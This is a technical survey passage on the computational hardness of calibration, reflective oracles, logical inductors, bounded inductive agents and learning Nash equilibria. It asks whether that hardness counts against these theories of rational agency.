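For forecasts of many separate events, we again derive the answer, using Foster and Hart's observation and Rubinstein's hardness result for constant errors. Suppose a smoothly calibrated forecaster predicts points of a *d*-dimensional cube, with distance measured by the root mean square, and each outcome is the image of the forecast under one of Rubinstein's maps. If the calibration error is a small enough constant, at least one forecast is an approximate fixed point of the map, and we can find it by testing them all. So unless PPAD is contained in P, no deterministic forecaster can guarantee even rough smooth calibration in total time polynomial in *d*.

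### Random forecasts in many dimensions

Hazan and Kakade asked whether ordinary calibration, with random forecasts, is also hard. Peng (2025), in *High dimensional online calibration in polynomial time*, notes that their theorem relies on the forecaster being deterministic. Earlier randomized methods chose forecasts from a grid and needed about (1/ε)^*d* rounds for *d* outcomes. Peng's method needs about *d*^(1/ε²) rounds, ignoring logarithmic factors in the exponent. This is polynomial in *d* for any fixed ε, and each round takes only about *d* log(1/ε) steps of computation.

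Peng's forecaster draws a time scale at random and announces how often each outcome occurred in a recent window of that length. Suppose the outcome is A for a year and then B for a year. Forecasts based on a two-year window are poor in the second year, but those based on a one-month window soon become accurate. Whenever forecasts at one scale are poor, the outcomes within shorter windows must have lower entropy, meaning they are more predictable. Entropy can't fall below zero, so forecasts can be poor at only a limited number of scales, and a random choice among log(*d*)/ε² scales is usually good.

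Peng's method is polynomial but still impractical here. For 100 outcomes and an error of 0.1, its formulas give about 460 scales (ignoring constants), with each window 10,000 times as long as the next shorter one. The longest window would last more than 10^1,800 days. A grid would need about 10^100 days, so Peng's method is better only when there are many more outcomes.

*High-Dimensional Calibration from Swap Regret* (Fishelson, Golowich and colleagues, 2025) extended the approach to forecasts in any bounded convex set, but its bound for *d* separate yes-or-no events is still exponential in *d*. In October 2026, Fishelson and Mohri gave a method that avoids this exponential dependence. It is calibrated after *d*^*O*(1/ε) rounds, both for one event with *d* outcomes and for *d* yes-or-no events. For *d* = 100 and ε = 0.1, that is about 10²⁰ rounds if we again ignore constants.

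Their algorithm takes averages and never solves an equation. Each day it stores a weighted average of the past outcomes, with weights proportional to 1, 1/3, 1/5 and so on, starting from the most recent. It then draws one of the stored averages as its forecast, using the same weights. If it rained on the first day and stayed dry on the second, the stored averages are 100% and 25%, so the third day's forecast is 25% with probability 3/4 and 100% with probability 1/4. The algorithm's guarantee holds even against an opponent who sees these odds before deciding whether it rains.

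Fishelson and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee an average error of ε within a number of rounds polynomial in both *d* and 1/ε. A learner can keep its swap regret low by always choosing the best reply to calibrated forecasts of its payoffs, so the number of rounds needed for calibration must grow exponentially, as it does for swap regret.

These methods also depend on keeping the random draw hidden. They still work if a program reads the forecaster's code and knows its odds. But if the program reads the drawn forecast and returns the outcome that forecast made less likely, the forecast is off by at least 50 percentage points. Randomizing therefore does not protect an agent surrounded by programs that react to its announced beliefs. A calibrated forecaster may also miss obvious patterns. If it rains every second day, a constant forecast of 50% is perfectly calibrated, but a bettor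 who knows the pattern can beat it every day.

### Agents that auction their decisions

An agent can also learn to act well without assigning probabilities to events. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) describes an agent that repeatedly chooses from a finite set of options, estimates the reward for its choice, and then receives that reward, a number between 0 and 1. The agent learns from a set of hypotheses, which are programs that each recommend an option and predict its reward.

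An agent is a boundedly rational inductive agent if it meets two conditions. First, its estimates must not exceed its rewards on average in the long run. Second, if a hypothesis infinitely often predicts a higher reward than the agent estimates, the agent must keep testing the hypothesis by following its recommendations. To justify rejecting it, the total reward on those tests must fall ever further short of the total the hypothesis predicted.

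An auction satisfies both conditions. Each hypothesis has an account and bids the reward it predicts, or its whole balance if that is less. The highest bidder chooses the option, pays its bid and receives the reward, and its bid becomes the agent's estimate. Every hypothesis also gets a small allowance each round, for example 1/(*ni*²) for hypothesis *i* in round *n*. Each hypothesis's allowances add up to infinity, so none is shut out forever, but the average total allowance per round goes to zero, which keeps the agent from overestimating in the long run.

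In the auction, the algorithm computes a finite list of bids and takes the largest. It doesn't have to find a price at which supply equals demand, and nothing has to remain consistent with the result.

One of their test cases resembles the liar paradox. Option A pays 1/2. Option B pays 1 if the agent's program chooses A, and 0 if it chooses B. An agent that correctly predicted both payoffs would want to switch, whichever option it was going to choose. In the auction, suppose hypothesis 1 recommends A and names 1/2, while hypothesis 2 recommends B and names 1. From the second round on, hypothesis 1 can always bid 1/2. Hypothesis 2 can win only if it has saved at least 1/2 from its allowance, and each time it wins, it loses its whole bid because B then pays 0. The allowance above therefore limits hypothesis 2, after the first round, to at most three wins in the first thousand rounds and seven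 in the first million.

The agent learns to take A and expect 1/2. It doesn't learn that B would have given a reward of 1 each time it chose A. The usual measure of regret compares the agent's rewards with those of the options it didn't take, and by this measure the agent loses 1/2 in almost every round. A deterministic agent can't avoid this regret here. Oesterheld and colleagues object to requiring an agent to randomize, since it may not always be able to do so independently of its surroundings.

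The agent's running time is close to the minimum. If every hypothesis runs in time of the order of *g*(*t*) in round *t*, the agent runs in time of the order of *g*(*t*)*q*(*t*), where *q* can grow as slowly as one likes. If the agent often has a real choice and an estimate below 1, it can't run within the order of *g*(*t*) itself, because some hypothesis could then compute the agent's choice, recommend a different option and name a reward of 1, and the agent would never test that hypothesis.

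If the agent can efficiently identify an option with a guaranteed payoff in each round, then in the long run its average reward is at least the average of those payoffs. A similar result covers payoffs that look random to an efficient observer. Suppose one option pays the 2^*t*-th binary digit of π in round *t* and another pays a known amount. If nobody with the agent's computing power can predict these digits better than chance, the agent learns to choose the digit when the known amount is below 1/2. All these results hold only in the limit, with no stated rate.

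In games, one of these agents can do worse than it would with a reflective oracle. Oesterheld and colleagues prove a folk theorem: two such agents can settle into almost any pattern of play that gives each of them more than it could guarantee itself by always making the same move. They can therefore learn to cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma. But in matching pennies no fixed move guarantees any win, so the theorem also allows a pair in which the matcher wins 90% of the time, whereas agents with a reflective oracle would each win half the time.

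### What each method keeps

None of the methods that need less computation reproduces a logical inductor's consistency between related sentences. A Kelly market's prices are consistent if every trader's beliefs are, because averaging preserves the rules of probability, but the traders then have to work out the logical relations themselves. Fishelson and Mohri's forecasts are averages of past outcomes, so they respect any linear relation that held on every past day, such as "exactly one of these two events happens", but this doesn't help with a mathematical sentence that nobody ever settles.

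If each sentence has its own defensive forecaster, nothing keeps the prices of related sentences consistent. One could add a trader that buys the lower-priced of two equivalent sentences and sells the other, but its orders would depend on both prices, so the forecaster would have to find them together. Each further sentence linked this way can add a dimension to the search. Merging sentences already known to be equivalent avoids this, but a logical inductor's prices also become consistent with connections that nobody has specified.

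In the table, self-knowledge means being accurate about things that depend on the method's own forecasts or choices.

| Method | Cost | Coherence between related sentences | Resistance to price-dependent bettors | Self-knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical inductor | PPAD-hard pricing and NP-hard budget checks | In the limit | Yes, if their orders are continuous and efficient to compute | In the limit |
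| Kelly market with fixed beliefs | One weighted average per price | Only if every trader is coherent | None | No guarantee |
| Defensive forecasting of one event | About log(1/ε) evaluations per forecast | None between separate forecasters | Yes, for the continuous orders it takes into account | Yes, for events that react continuously to the forecast |
| Deterministic smooth calibration of many events | PPAD-hard, even at a constant error | Not required | Yes, for orders that vary smoothly with the forecast alone | Yes, for events that react continuously to the forecasts |
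| Randomized calibration | Cheap per round, but *d*^*O*(1/ε) rounds | Linear relations that held on every past day, with Fishelson and Mohri's method | Yes, for orders based on the forecast alone, if the draw cannot affect the outcome | Fails for programs that read the draw |
| Bounded inductive agent | Slightly more than its hypotheses | Open question | Sets no prices | Learns what its choices pay, but not what others would have paid |

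## Must all agents settle on the same fixed point, and can they learn it?

Agents that predict one another have to use the same fixed point, because each agent's predictions are accurate only if the others act on the same beliefs. A forecaster that works alone can use whichever fixed point it finds. A reflective oracle both finds a consistent set of beliefs and, because every agent queries the same oracle, ensures that they all use that set.

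### Two correct oracles and a collision

For the two drivers who must each choose a side of the road, one reflective oracle makes both keep left, another makes both keep right, and a third makes each toss a fair coin.

Suppose the first driver uses the oracle that makes both keep left, and the second uses the one that makes both keep right. They collide every time. Yet it follows from the definition that neither oracle breaks the rule. The rule requires an oracle to be right only about what programs do when they run with that same oracle, and the second driver would keep left with the first driver's oracle.

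Sharing an oracle guarantees accurate predictions, but not a good result. If both drivers use the oracle that tosses coins, they still collide half the time, and each correctly expects this.

In two-player zero-sum games, agents don't need a shared oracle. Roughgarden explains that any two strategies that maximize the players' guaranteed payoffs form an equilibrium, so one player's strategy from one equilibrium also forms an equilibrium with the other player's strategy from another. Players with different oracles may mispredict each other's moves, but neither could gain by switching strategies.

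A mismatch between agents' oracles is harder to repair when the oracles cover all programs. An agent with such an oracle can represent every strategy that programs can compute using that oracle. But some reflective oracles are far more powerful than others, so an agent with a different oracle may follow a strategy outside that class. Wyeth and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that all players use the same oracle.

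### Choosing an equilibrium costs more than finding one

Agents could agree by each picking the best equilibrium. Finding some equilibrium of a two-player game is PPAD-complete, but finding one with a required property is NP-hard. Itzhak Gilboa and Eitan Zemel showed in 1989 that it is NP-hard to decide whether a game has an equilibrium with a given payoff. *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria* (Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras, 2026) relies on Vincent Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm's results that it is also NP-hard to decide whether a two-player game has more than one equilibrium, and whether a player uses a particular move with a particular probability in some equilibrium.

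Conitzer and Sandholm's proof turns a logical formula into a game that always has one poor equilibrium, where both players choose a fallback move. Each of the other moves names a variable, a value for a variable, or a clause. If some assignment satisfies the formula, the game also has a better equilibrium, where each player picks one of the assignment's values at random. Naming a clause gives a high payoff when the opponent's values do not satisfy it, so if the assignment fails, a player can gain by switching to such a move. Deciding whether the better equilibrium exists therefore means deciding whether the formula is satisfiable. Since agents with a reflective oracle play Nash equilibria, and every equilibrium comes from some oracle, it is also NP-hard to decide whether any reflective oracle would give the agents a stated payoff.

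Agents could instead agree on a method and accept whichever equilibrium it reaches. Many standard methods follow a path, including homotopy methods and the Lemke–Howson algorithm for two-player games. A homotopy method starts with a game whose equilibrium is obvious, gradually changes the payoffs into those of the real game, and follows the equilibrium as it moves. In 2013 Paul Goldberg, Christos Papadimitriou and Rahul Savani proved that finding the equilibrium at the end of these paths is PSPACE-complete, which means it is as hard as any problem a computer can solve with polynomial memory, a class that includes all of NP.

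The End-of-Line problem shows where the extra difficulty comes from. Any unknown end in the network, on any path, solves that problem. Suppose we ask instead for the end of the path that starts at the all-zeros node. Each node on that path can record a computer's entire memory at one moment, with an arrow to the node for the next moment, and Bennett's bookkeeping method makes every step reversible. The end of the path then contains the result of the computation, perhaps after exponentially many steps. We can't learn that result from an end elsewhere in the network.

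### What a shared algorithm can do

Agents that all run the same deterministic algorithm on the same description of the game get the same output, so each can play its part without exchanging messages. Any algorithm that finds some equilibrium will do, so the agents do not have to compute a prescribed one and can avoid the PSPACE-complete problem of finding where a particular path ends. They still have to compute a fixed point, which is PPAD-hard.

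The descriptions must match in every detail that affects the output. An algorithm that gives priority to the first move on the list would send the drivers to different sides if one of them listed "left" first and the other "right". If the algorithm uses random numbers, the agents must also use the same ones.

Agents can share the limit-computable oracle of Leike and colleagues in this way. If two agents run its search in the same order and stop after the same number of steps, their tables will be identical, but both may be wrong about a program that takes longer to finish. A common procedure therefore lets agents agree with almost no extra computation, but it doesn't reduce the computation needed for consistency.

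### How much players must tell one another

Economists often respond to hardness results by saying that players will reach an equilibrium through experience, without calculating it. Results in communication complexity limit how quickly this can happen. They use a model in which each player starts out knowing only their own payoffs, and the players exchange messages until they find an equilibrium. Researchers count only the bits exchanged, not the time spent calculating.

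These bounds also apply to learning. Suppose *n* players, each with two moves, learn by watching one another. Each round reveals one bit per player, so if they reach an equilibrium within *T* rounds, they could find it by exchanging *nT* bits.

Babichenko and Rubinstein (2016), in *Communication complexity of approximate Nash equilibria*, prove that *n* players with two moves each may need to exchange a number of bits exponential in *n* to find an approximate Nash equilibrium. This holds even if the players use random numbers, tolerate a small constant error, and let a small constant share of players exceed it. The bound doesn't depend on any unproved assumption, so it would hold even if every problem in PPAD were easy.

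The proof for two players, which Roughgarden presents in detail, begins with the number of queries needed to solve End-of-Line. A "simulation theorem" converts this number into a bound on how much two people must communicate when each knows part of the network. The proof then encodes the network as a continuous map and the map as a game, much as the PPAD-hardness proofs do. For two players with *N* moves each and a small constant error, the number of bits they must exchange grows as a power of *N*.

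Earlier bounds covered only exact equilibria. *On the Communication Complexity of Approximate Nash Equilibria* (2013) notes that one of them uses a game whose equilibrium probabilities have exponentially long descriptions, which an approximate equilibrium can avoid. *Near-Optimal Communication Lower Bounds for Approximate Nash Equilibria* (2018) cites a method that finds a two-player equilibrium with an error of 0.382 by communicating only a fixed power of log *N* bits.

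The exponential bound matters when payoffs are private and the tables are large. With 30 players, each player's table has about a billion entries. Programs that can read one another's source code already have this information. Even if they could not, a thousand programs that each make one oracle call about each of three others could share all their return probabilities by exchanging 8,000 numbers. They would still have to compute the fixed point, and more communication would not help with that.

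### Rules that ignore the other players' payoffs

Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell studied uncoupled dynamics, in which each player adjusts to what the others do without using the others' payoffs. They proved in 2003 that no smooth deterministic rule of this type leads to a Nash equilibrium in every game. *Nash, Conley, and Computation* (Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2022) describes later work by Hart and Mas-Colell that uses "fooling arguments" to rule out several other uncoupled rules.

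The following game shows how a fooling argument works. The row player's payoff comes first.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| **B** | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| **C** | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 1, 1 |

The only equilibrium in which neither player randomizes is the one where both play C. Suppose each player's next move depends only on their own payoffs and the last pair of moves, perhaps with some randomness. Suppose also that the rule must settle on a non-random equilibrium in every game that has one. A player whose last move was a best reply must then repeat it, because the opponent's payoffs, which the player can't see, might make the last pair of moves the only such equilibrium, and the rule would have to stay there.

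At every pair of moves except C and C, exactly one player is playing a best reply, so only the other can switch. To reach the equilibrium at C and C, that player would have to switch to C while the opponent is already playing C. But every move is a best reply to C, so a player facing C never switches. The players therefore never reach the equilibrium unless they start there.

A longer memory removes this obstacle. Suppose each player repeats a move only if it was a best reply and the last two rounds were identical, and otherwise chooses at random. If a non-random equilibrium exists, the players will eventually play it twice in a row and then stay there. With *n* players, two moves each and one such equilibrium, this may take about 4ⁿ rounds, or a trillion for 20 players. No uncoupled rule can avoid exponential growth in general, because finding these equilibria also requires exponential communication,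 a bound cited by Babichenko and Rubinstein. Hart and Mas-Colell found a randomized uncoupled rule that almost always reaches approximate equilibria too.

### A loop that cannot attract everything

Milionis and colleagues consider rules that may use every player's payoffs. Each rule is a continuous function that determines how the players' strategies move from their current position, without randomness or memory of earlier play.

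They give a game in which no such rule leads from every starting point to the equilibria. It is a variant of rock-paper-scissors whose equilibria form a closed, six-sided loop in the four-dimensional space of strategies. If every starting point flowed steadily to the loop, the motion would shrink the whole space onto it. That is impossible because the loop surrounds a hole and the space has none. A rubber disc likewise cannot shrink onto its own rim without tearing. Some starting points must therefore lead to cycles or to resting points that are not equilibria. The proof makes this argument precise with the Conley index, which describes the shape of a region that attracts its surroundings.

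The impossibility also holds for sets of ε-approximate equilibria, for ε up to about 0.09 when payoffs range from 0 to 1. This version covers a family of games that is not vanishingly rare, whereas the loop in the original game requires payoffs to coincide exactly.

Biggar and colleagues point out that the theorem uses a demanding definition of convergence. This definition requires a measure of progress that has the same value at every equilibrium in a connected set, such as the loop. Under a weaker definition, the simple rule of choosing one equilibrium and moving straight towards it converges in every game.

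That rule requires the players to know the equilibrium before they take their first step. The direction of a single step gives a line that contains the equilibrium. Along a line, the equilibrium conditions of a two-player game become quadratic inequalities in one variable, and a computer can quickly find where they all hold by sorting their roots. So if the steps of this rule were easy to compute, every problem in PPAD would have a polynomial-time algorithm.

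Biggar and colleagues also construct a rule that divides the strategies into regions with different destinations. If a game has a single equilibrium, every step points straight at it, but if it has several, a step from a random point almost never points at any of them. So one step from a random point would almost always be enough to tell whether there is more than one equilibrium. If these steps were easy to compute, every problem in NP would have a fast randomized algorithm.

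They conjecture that if any rule with easily computed steps reached an equilibrium in every game, then P would equal PPAD. This is not obvious, because the rule might take exponentially many steps. They prove a weaker result, that if such a rule also had an easily computed score that improved at every step, all of PPAD would lie inside PLS, the class of problems solved by score-improving search. They also show that a proof of the full conjecture probably cannot treat the rule as a black box, because polynomially many queries to a convergent rule can fail to reveal an equilibrium.

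### Why Kalai and Lehrer's players succeed

Kalai and Lehrer proved that players who know only their own payoffs approach equilibrium if they learn from everyone's moves by Bayes' rule and their beliefs contain a grain of truth. A player's beliefs contain a grain of truth if they give positive probability to the strategies the other players actually follow.

For every ε, there is a round after which, with probability above 1 − ε, every player's beliefs about future play are within ε of the true probabilities. Since each player responds optimally to those beliefs, play is close to that of an approximate Nash equilibrium of the repeated game.

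The proof first uses a result by David Blackwell and Lester Dubins that a mixture of hypotheses makes predictions that converge to the true probabilities if it gives the truth positive weight. The bound on logarithmic loss is the same as in a Kelly market. If the true strategies have a weight of 1/1,000, the mixture's expected total loss exceeds that of the true probabilities by at most ln 1,000, or about 6.9. On average, then, at most about 690 rounds have an expected excess loss above 0.01, but those rounds may come at any time.

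The example of the drivers shows how hard it is to arrange a grain of truth. Suppose each driver is certain that the other always keeps to one side, but doesn't know which. The first thinks left is more likely and the second thinks right is, so they collide on the first day. Each has now seen which side the other uses, so both switch and collide again. Each has then seen the other change sides, which both had considered impossible.

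Adding "switches after a collision" to the list of strategies the agents consider changes their best responses, which may again be missing from the list. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* describes this circularity for classes of strategies in general and concludes that a suitable class must itself be a fixed point.

With one shared strategy, the drivers can learn to agree while holding correct beliefs about each other (a derivation). Each tosses a coin every day to choose a side until both choose the same one, then keeps to that side. This strategy is a best response to itself, so if both drivers expect it and follow it, their beliefs are correct. They take two days on average to agree and don't need to settle on a side beforehand, but they do need matching expectations about how the other will learn.

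Kalai and Lehrer's theorem does not contradict Hart and Mas-Colell's, because the two rest on different assumptions. Hart and Mas-Colell's uncoupled rules must work whatever the other players' payoffs are. Kalai and Lehrer assume that each player's beliefs already allow for the strategies that the others' payoffs and beliefs will produce, so these beliefs link the players before the first move. For players with a reflective oracle, their shared oracle provides this link.

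The result of Milionis and colleagues does not apply to Kalai and Lehrer's players, because it does not cover rules that depend on the history of play. The impossibility results also concern equilibria of a single round, whereas Kalai and Lehrer's players approach equilibria of the repeated game, which can include cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma under the threat of later punishment.

The communication bounds don't conflict with Kalai and Lehrer's result either, because it puts no limit on the number of rounds. For example, suppose there are 20 players with two moves each, and a player gives equal weight to every possible table of one-bit payoffs for one opponent. The table has about a million entries, so the bound on the total loss rises from 6.9 to about 730,000, and it doubles with each additional player.

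### Agents that predict their own actions

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* extends Kalai and Lehrer's approach to agents that include themselves in the world they predict. Each hypothesis is a "universe", a program that generates both the agent's actions and its observations. The agent updates its beliefs on both, so its choice of action can be evidence about how similar agents will act.

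In a prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself, for instance, the agent can conclude that the copy will cooperate if it does. It therefore cooperates, since mutual cooperation gives a higher payoff than mutual defection. In a Nash equilibrium both would defect, because each would treat the other's choice as fixed. The paper therefore introduces a separate concept, the subjective embedded equilibrium, in which each agent responds optimally to its beliefs, including beliefs about how similar it is to others, and nothing that happens contradicts those beliefs.

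The convergence theorem again requires a grain of truth, this time about the entire universe, including the agent itself. Each agent must also give every finite history positive probability, so that it can evaluate actions it would never take. Under these assumptions, the agents' predictions converge to the true probabilities, and their play in repeated games approaches a subjective embedded equilibrium.

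This does little to narrow down which equilibrium they reach. The paper proves that for any deterministic strategy and environment, some beliefs make that strategy a best response. An agent may never depart from its routine, like the players in Leike and colleagues' example, but here the reason is that it would take a departure as a sign that it lives in a terrible universe. It can still perfectly predict what actually happens.

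The second half of the paper gives two constructions of beliefs that satisfy the grain of truth assumption. One uses an ordinary reflective oracle. The other uses a reflective universal inductor, a mixture of programs that may query an oracle about the mixture's own predictions. The oracle applies the usual threshold rule to the mixture's probability for the next bit. Before a program makes any oracle calls for an output bit, it must compute a limit on how many it can make.

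The paper proves that such an oracle exists for every suitable prior, but leaves open whether there is only one. All agents must share the oracle and, in this version, the prior. Because calls are limited, the agents can't plan exactly over an infinite future, but they still approach a subjective equilibrium if they look further and further ahead with ever smaller errors. An agent with a fixed planning horizon may never learn to respond well.

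The paper describes the inductor as "a consistent fixed point" that lets agents avoid an endless regress of predictions. An agent with the oracle avoids the regress because it can get a prediction without simulating any agent. But the oracle has to provide the fixed point, and the following derivation shows that no algorithm can compute such an oracle.

Suppose an algorithm could compute the oracle's answer probabilities to any precision. A program could then use it to print, at every step, a bit that the mixture gives a probability of at most 1/2. This program would make no oracle calls, so it would be part of the mixture, and the mixture's predictions would have to converge to the sequence it prints. They could not, because the mixture would never give the next bit a probability above 1/2.

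Finding the oracle is still hard if we restrict the mixture to a finite list of programs (another derivation). Let each program print its own number, make a few oracle calls, and then print 0 or 1. The number identifies the program, so once it has been printed, the mixture's probability for the next bit is that program's true probability. The oracle for the mixture must therefore satisfy the same conditions as a reflective oracle for the list, so finding one is PPAD-hard, even with any constant tolerance below 1/2.

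The paper compares its inductor to a neural network trained on records of agents that predict one another. Such a network also predicts without an endless regress, but its predictions may be wrong, and agents who act on them may change the behaviour that the network learned from. The paper suggests that explicitly reasoning through a few levels of mutual prediction could improve an imperfect network's answers. Whether training can reliably approximate the ideal predictor remains an open problem.

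## Does the hardness count against these theories of agency?

The hardness results suggest an objection to reflective oracles and logical inductors as theories of rational agency:

1. A theory of how rational agents reason should describe something that real agents could at least approach.
2. Reflective oracles and logical inductors require fixed points that no efficient algorithm can find, unless PPAD is contained in P.
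3. These theories therefore fail, either as a description of how agents behave or as an ideal for them to aim at.

The earlier sections support the second premise, at least for programs that depend heavily on one another. The dispute is mostly about the first premise, and it depends on what a theory is for. A theory can be right about how agents should behave even if they don't behave that way, just as arithmetic remains the standard for people who get their sums wrong.

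### Markets and laptops

Economists and computer scientists have had this argument about the Nash equilibrium. In *Computing Equilibria*, Roughgarden (2009) traces the idea that markets carry out a computation back at least to Adam Smith's invisible hand. He argues that if the people in a market have limited computing power, an equilibrium is a credible prediction only if they could compute it with reasonable effort. This kind of criticism dates back at least to 1957, when Michael Rabin described a three-move game that the second player can always win, although no computer program can play the winning strategy. The computer scientist Kamal Jain later argued that a market can't find an equilibrium if a laptop can't.

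Daskalakis, Goldberg and Papadimitriou (2009), in *The Complexity of Computing a Nash Equilibrium*, say that an equilibrium should exist in every game, be a believable prediction of behaviour, and be "efficiently computable if it is to be taken seriously as a prediction". They write that if the fastest computers would need lifetimes of the universe to find an equilibrium, it is "ludicrous to expect that it can be arrived at in real life". Both remarks are about predicting what agents will do, and don't imply that an equilibrium is a bad ideal.

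Stable matching is one concept that passes the test. A stable matching assigns doctors to hospitals so that no doctor and hospital would both prefer each other to their assigned partners. With 1,000 of each, there are more than 10²⁵⁰⁰ possible assignments, but an algorithm by David Gale and Lloyd Shapley takes on the order of a million steps to find a stable one. A variant was in use several years before Gale and Shapley analysed the algorithm.

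The argument that a market can't find an equilibrium if a laptop can't assumes that people and nature are "doing some kind of computation", as Papadimitriou puts it in Pacific Standard's *Could Economics Benefit From Computer Science Thinking?* Suppose a million traders each take a thousand computing steps per round and reach an equilibrium within a thousand rounds. A laptop given their procedures and payoffs could simulate them all in 10¹² steps, or about 17 minutes at a billion steps a second. If such traders reached an equilibrium in every game, simulating them would be a fast algorithm for finding equilibria, and PPAD-hardness is evidence that none exists. The same reasoning applies to programs that adjust their beliefs about one another, whatever method they use.

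According to MIT News, many economists assume that a market's equilibrium may be hard to find but will describe the market accurately once someone finds it. The simulation argument casts doubt on this assumption, because a market that reached its equilibrium quickly would have done so by a process that a computer could copy. But the argument shows only that every fast process fails in some games, and those might not include the games that describe real markets.

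Daskalakis, Goldberg and Papadimitriou conclude only that their result raises concerns about the Nash equilibrium as a general-purpose method of predicting behaviour. They thought an algorithm that runs in polynomial time for every fixed error would largely remove those concerns. Rubinstein's later result for two-player games rules out such an algorithm, assuming the exponential time hypothesis for PPAD.

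In his Barbados lectures, Roughgarden notes that many games have several equilibria, which limits what the concept can predict even when all of them are easy to find. He adds that a critic of the concept should offer an alternative, such as correlated equilibrium. He also cautions that a fast algorithm is weak evidence that players will reach an equilibrium, because people in a game don't normally solve linear programs.

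A simple learning process would be better evidence, and two-player zero-sum games have one. Each player works out how well every move would have done against the opponent's past play, and chooses the better moves with higher probability. If the players have 2,000 moves between them, their average strategies come within 0.1 of an equilibrium after roughly 760 rounds, ignoring constant factors. A related process, in which players always choose the best reply to the opponent's average past play, can fail in other games. In 1964 Shapley found a game with three moves per player in which it never settles on an equilibrium. In these examples, players learn an equilibrium in the kind of game that computers can solve quickly, which gives the argument from hardness some support.

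### Do agents meet the hard cases?

PPAD-hardness concerns the worst case, so the problems that agents face may be easier. Results about random games do little to settle this. Roughgarden points out that under the most popular definitions of a random game, many well-studied kinds of structured game have probability zero. Roughgarden prefers to state what structure an application has and then ask whether that structure makes the problem easy.

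In anonymous games, a player cares how many others choose each move but not who they are, as in a crowded network. Daskalakis, Goldberg and Papadimitriou report that for every fixed error, a polynomial-time algorithm finds approximate equilibria in a broad class of these games. Similar structure would help programs that predict one another. Suppose a thousand identical programs each react continuously to the average forecast for the whole group. If every program gets the same forecast, the search for a fixed point has one dimension instead of a thousand, and bisection is enough.

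A game's structure can also guarantee that players will reach an equilibrium without guaranteeing that they'll reach it soon. In a congestion game, players choose resources such as roads, and the delay on each resource depends on how many players use it. Whenever a driver switches to a faster route, an overall score falls. The score can't fall forever, so the drivers eventually reach an equilibrium in which nobody randomizes. But they may need exponentially many switches, and finding such an equilibrium by any method is as hard as any problem in PLS, the class of problems that ask for a solution no small change can improve.

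The argument from typical cases, then, may well be right for a particular group of agents, but it is less useful for defending theories that claim to cover every case. A reflective oracle for all programs has to answer queries about the hard lists as well as the easy ones. A logical inductor has to resist every efficient trader, including traders designed to make pricing difficult, and its prices eventually solve the fixed-point problems in any efficiently written sequence. Adding assumptions about the world could exclude hard cases from either theory, but would make the theory less general.

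### What an unlimited oracle isolates

Defenders of reflective oracles can reject the first premise, because nobody proposes the oracle as a method of reasoning. Wyeth and colleagues say they use computability theory "only as a conceptual tool" for a problem in game theory. Fallenstein and colleagues describe the perfect Bayesian reasoner as unrealistic but useful as a "first approximation" to real agents. They suggest that studying perfect reasoners inside their environment could help show which features of real systems come from limited computation and which from being part of the world.

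In matching pennies, for example, limited computation can't be the only reason that the players randomize, because even unlimited computing power wouldn't let them make consistent definite predictions. This is true however hard it is to find a fixed point.

The method works less well when the two causes interact. The search for consistent beliefs becomes PPAD-hard only when computation is limited and the programs also predict one another in a circle, so we can't learn how agents in that position behave from a theory that removes the limits. The theory's result that agents play Nash equilibria may not apply to them, since some learning methods that need less computation lead to correlated equilibria instead. Besides providing computing power, the oracle also gives every agent the same fixed point.

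### A proof that the properties are compatible

Garrabrant and colleagues write that logical inductors "are not intended for practical use" and have "abysmal runtime and uncomputable convergence bounds". Efficiency is one of their 17 requirements for good reasoning about logic, and they acknowledge that their algorithm fails to meet it.

They offer a proof that many of the other requirements can hold together, which was not obvious. For example, no computable method can both become logically consistent in the limit and grow certain of every universal statement as it sees more of that statement's instances. An earlier proposal by Hutter and others had many desirable properties but no computable approximation. Garrabrant and colleagues designed their algorithm to meet just two of the requirements, computability and resistance to exploitation, and proved that ten others follow. The proof does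 not depend on the algorithm being fast, so the hardness of pricing is no objection to the result.

But the proof does not extend to efficient reasoners, because no logical inductor can compute its prices in polynomial time. This limit doesn't depend on any assumption about PPAD. An efficient reasoner would therefore fail to satisfy some part of the definition, and the theory provides no ranking of which failures would be worse.

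Garrabrant and colleagues also hope that logical inductors can replace perfect reasoners in economic models, and that relating practical methods to an ideal known to behave well will help designers make AI systems reliable. They compare their work to Solomonoff induction, which can't be computed, but whose basic method of consulting many predictors, rewarding accuracy and penalizing complexity is now common in statistics and machine learning. An ideal can therefore be useful without being computable, although this one success doesn't show that logical induction will also lead to good methods.

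### Is Bayesian inference any better off?

Bayesian inference, which updates probabilities by Bayes' rule, is intractable too, yet many people treat it as the standard for reasoning under uncertainty. It even requires agents to know all the consequences of what they know. Garrabrant and colleagues use the example that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If this is true, a perfect Bayesian must be at least as sure of it as of 1 + 1 = 2, without doing any calculation.

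Rough answers can also be hard to compute. Suppose a fair coin sets each of the *m* variables in a logical formula, and one extra bit, *z*. A reliable witness then reports that either the formula is true and *z* is 1, or all *m* + 1 bits are 0. If *N* assignments satisfy the formula, *N* + 1 outcomes fit the report, and *z* is 1 in *N* of them. The probability that *z* is 1 is therefore *N*/(*N* + 1), which is 0 if the formula is unsatisfiable and at least 1/2 otherwise. An estimate with an error below 1/4 would show whether the formula is satisfiable, so even approximate Bayesian inference is NP-hard.

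A fast method for approximate Bayesian inference would also solve every problem in PPAD. If hardness alone were a reason to reject an ideal, it would count more strongly against Bayesian inference than against the fixed-point theories.

A Bayesian still has one definite target, set by the prior and the evidence, which here is *N*/(*N* + 1). A better approximation is one that lies closer to it. If two Bayesians share a prior and evidence, their estimates also get closer to each other as they approach the right answer. Agents looking for consistent beliefs may have several targets, so two of them can each find a perfectly consistent set of beliefs and still collide, like the drivers with different oracles.

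Approximate fixed points can be far from exact ones, so extra computation may also replace an answer instead of refining it. Suppose a program returns 1 with probability 20.1% when the forecast is 20%, no forecast below 80% is more accurate, and the only exactly accurate forecast is 90%. A forecaster who accepts an error of one percentage point can announce 20%, but one who accepts only a hundredth of a point has to announce at least 80%.

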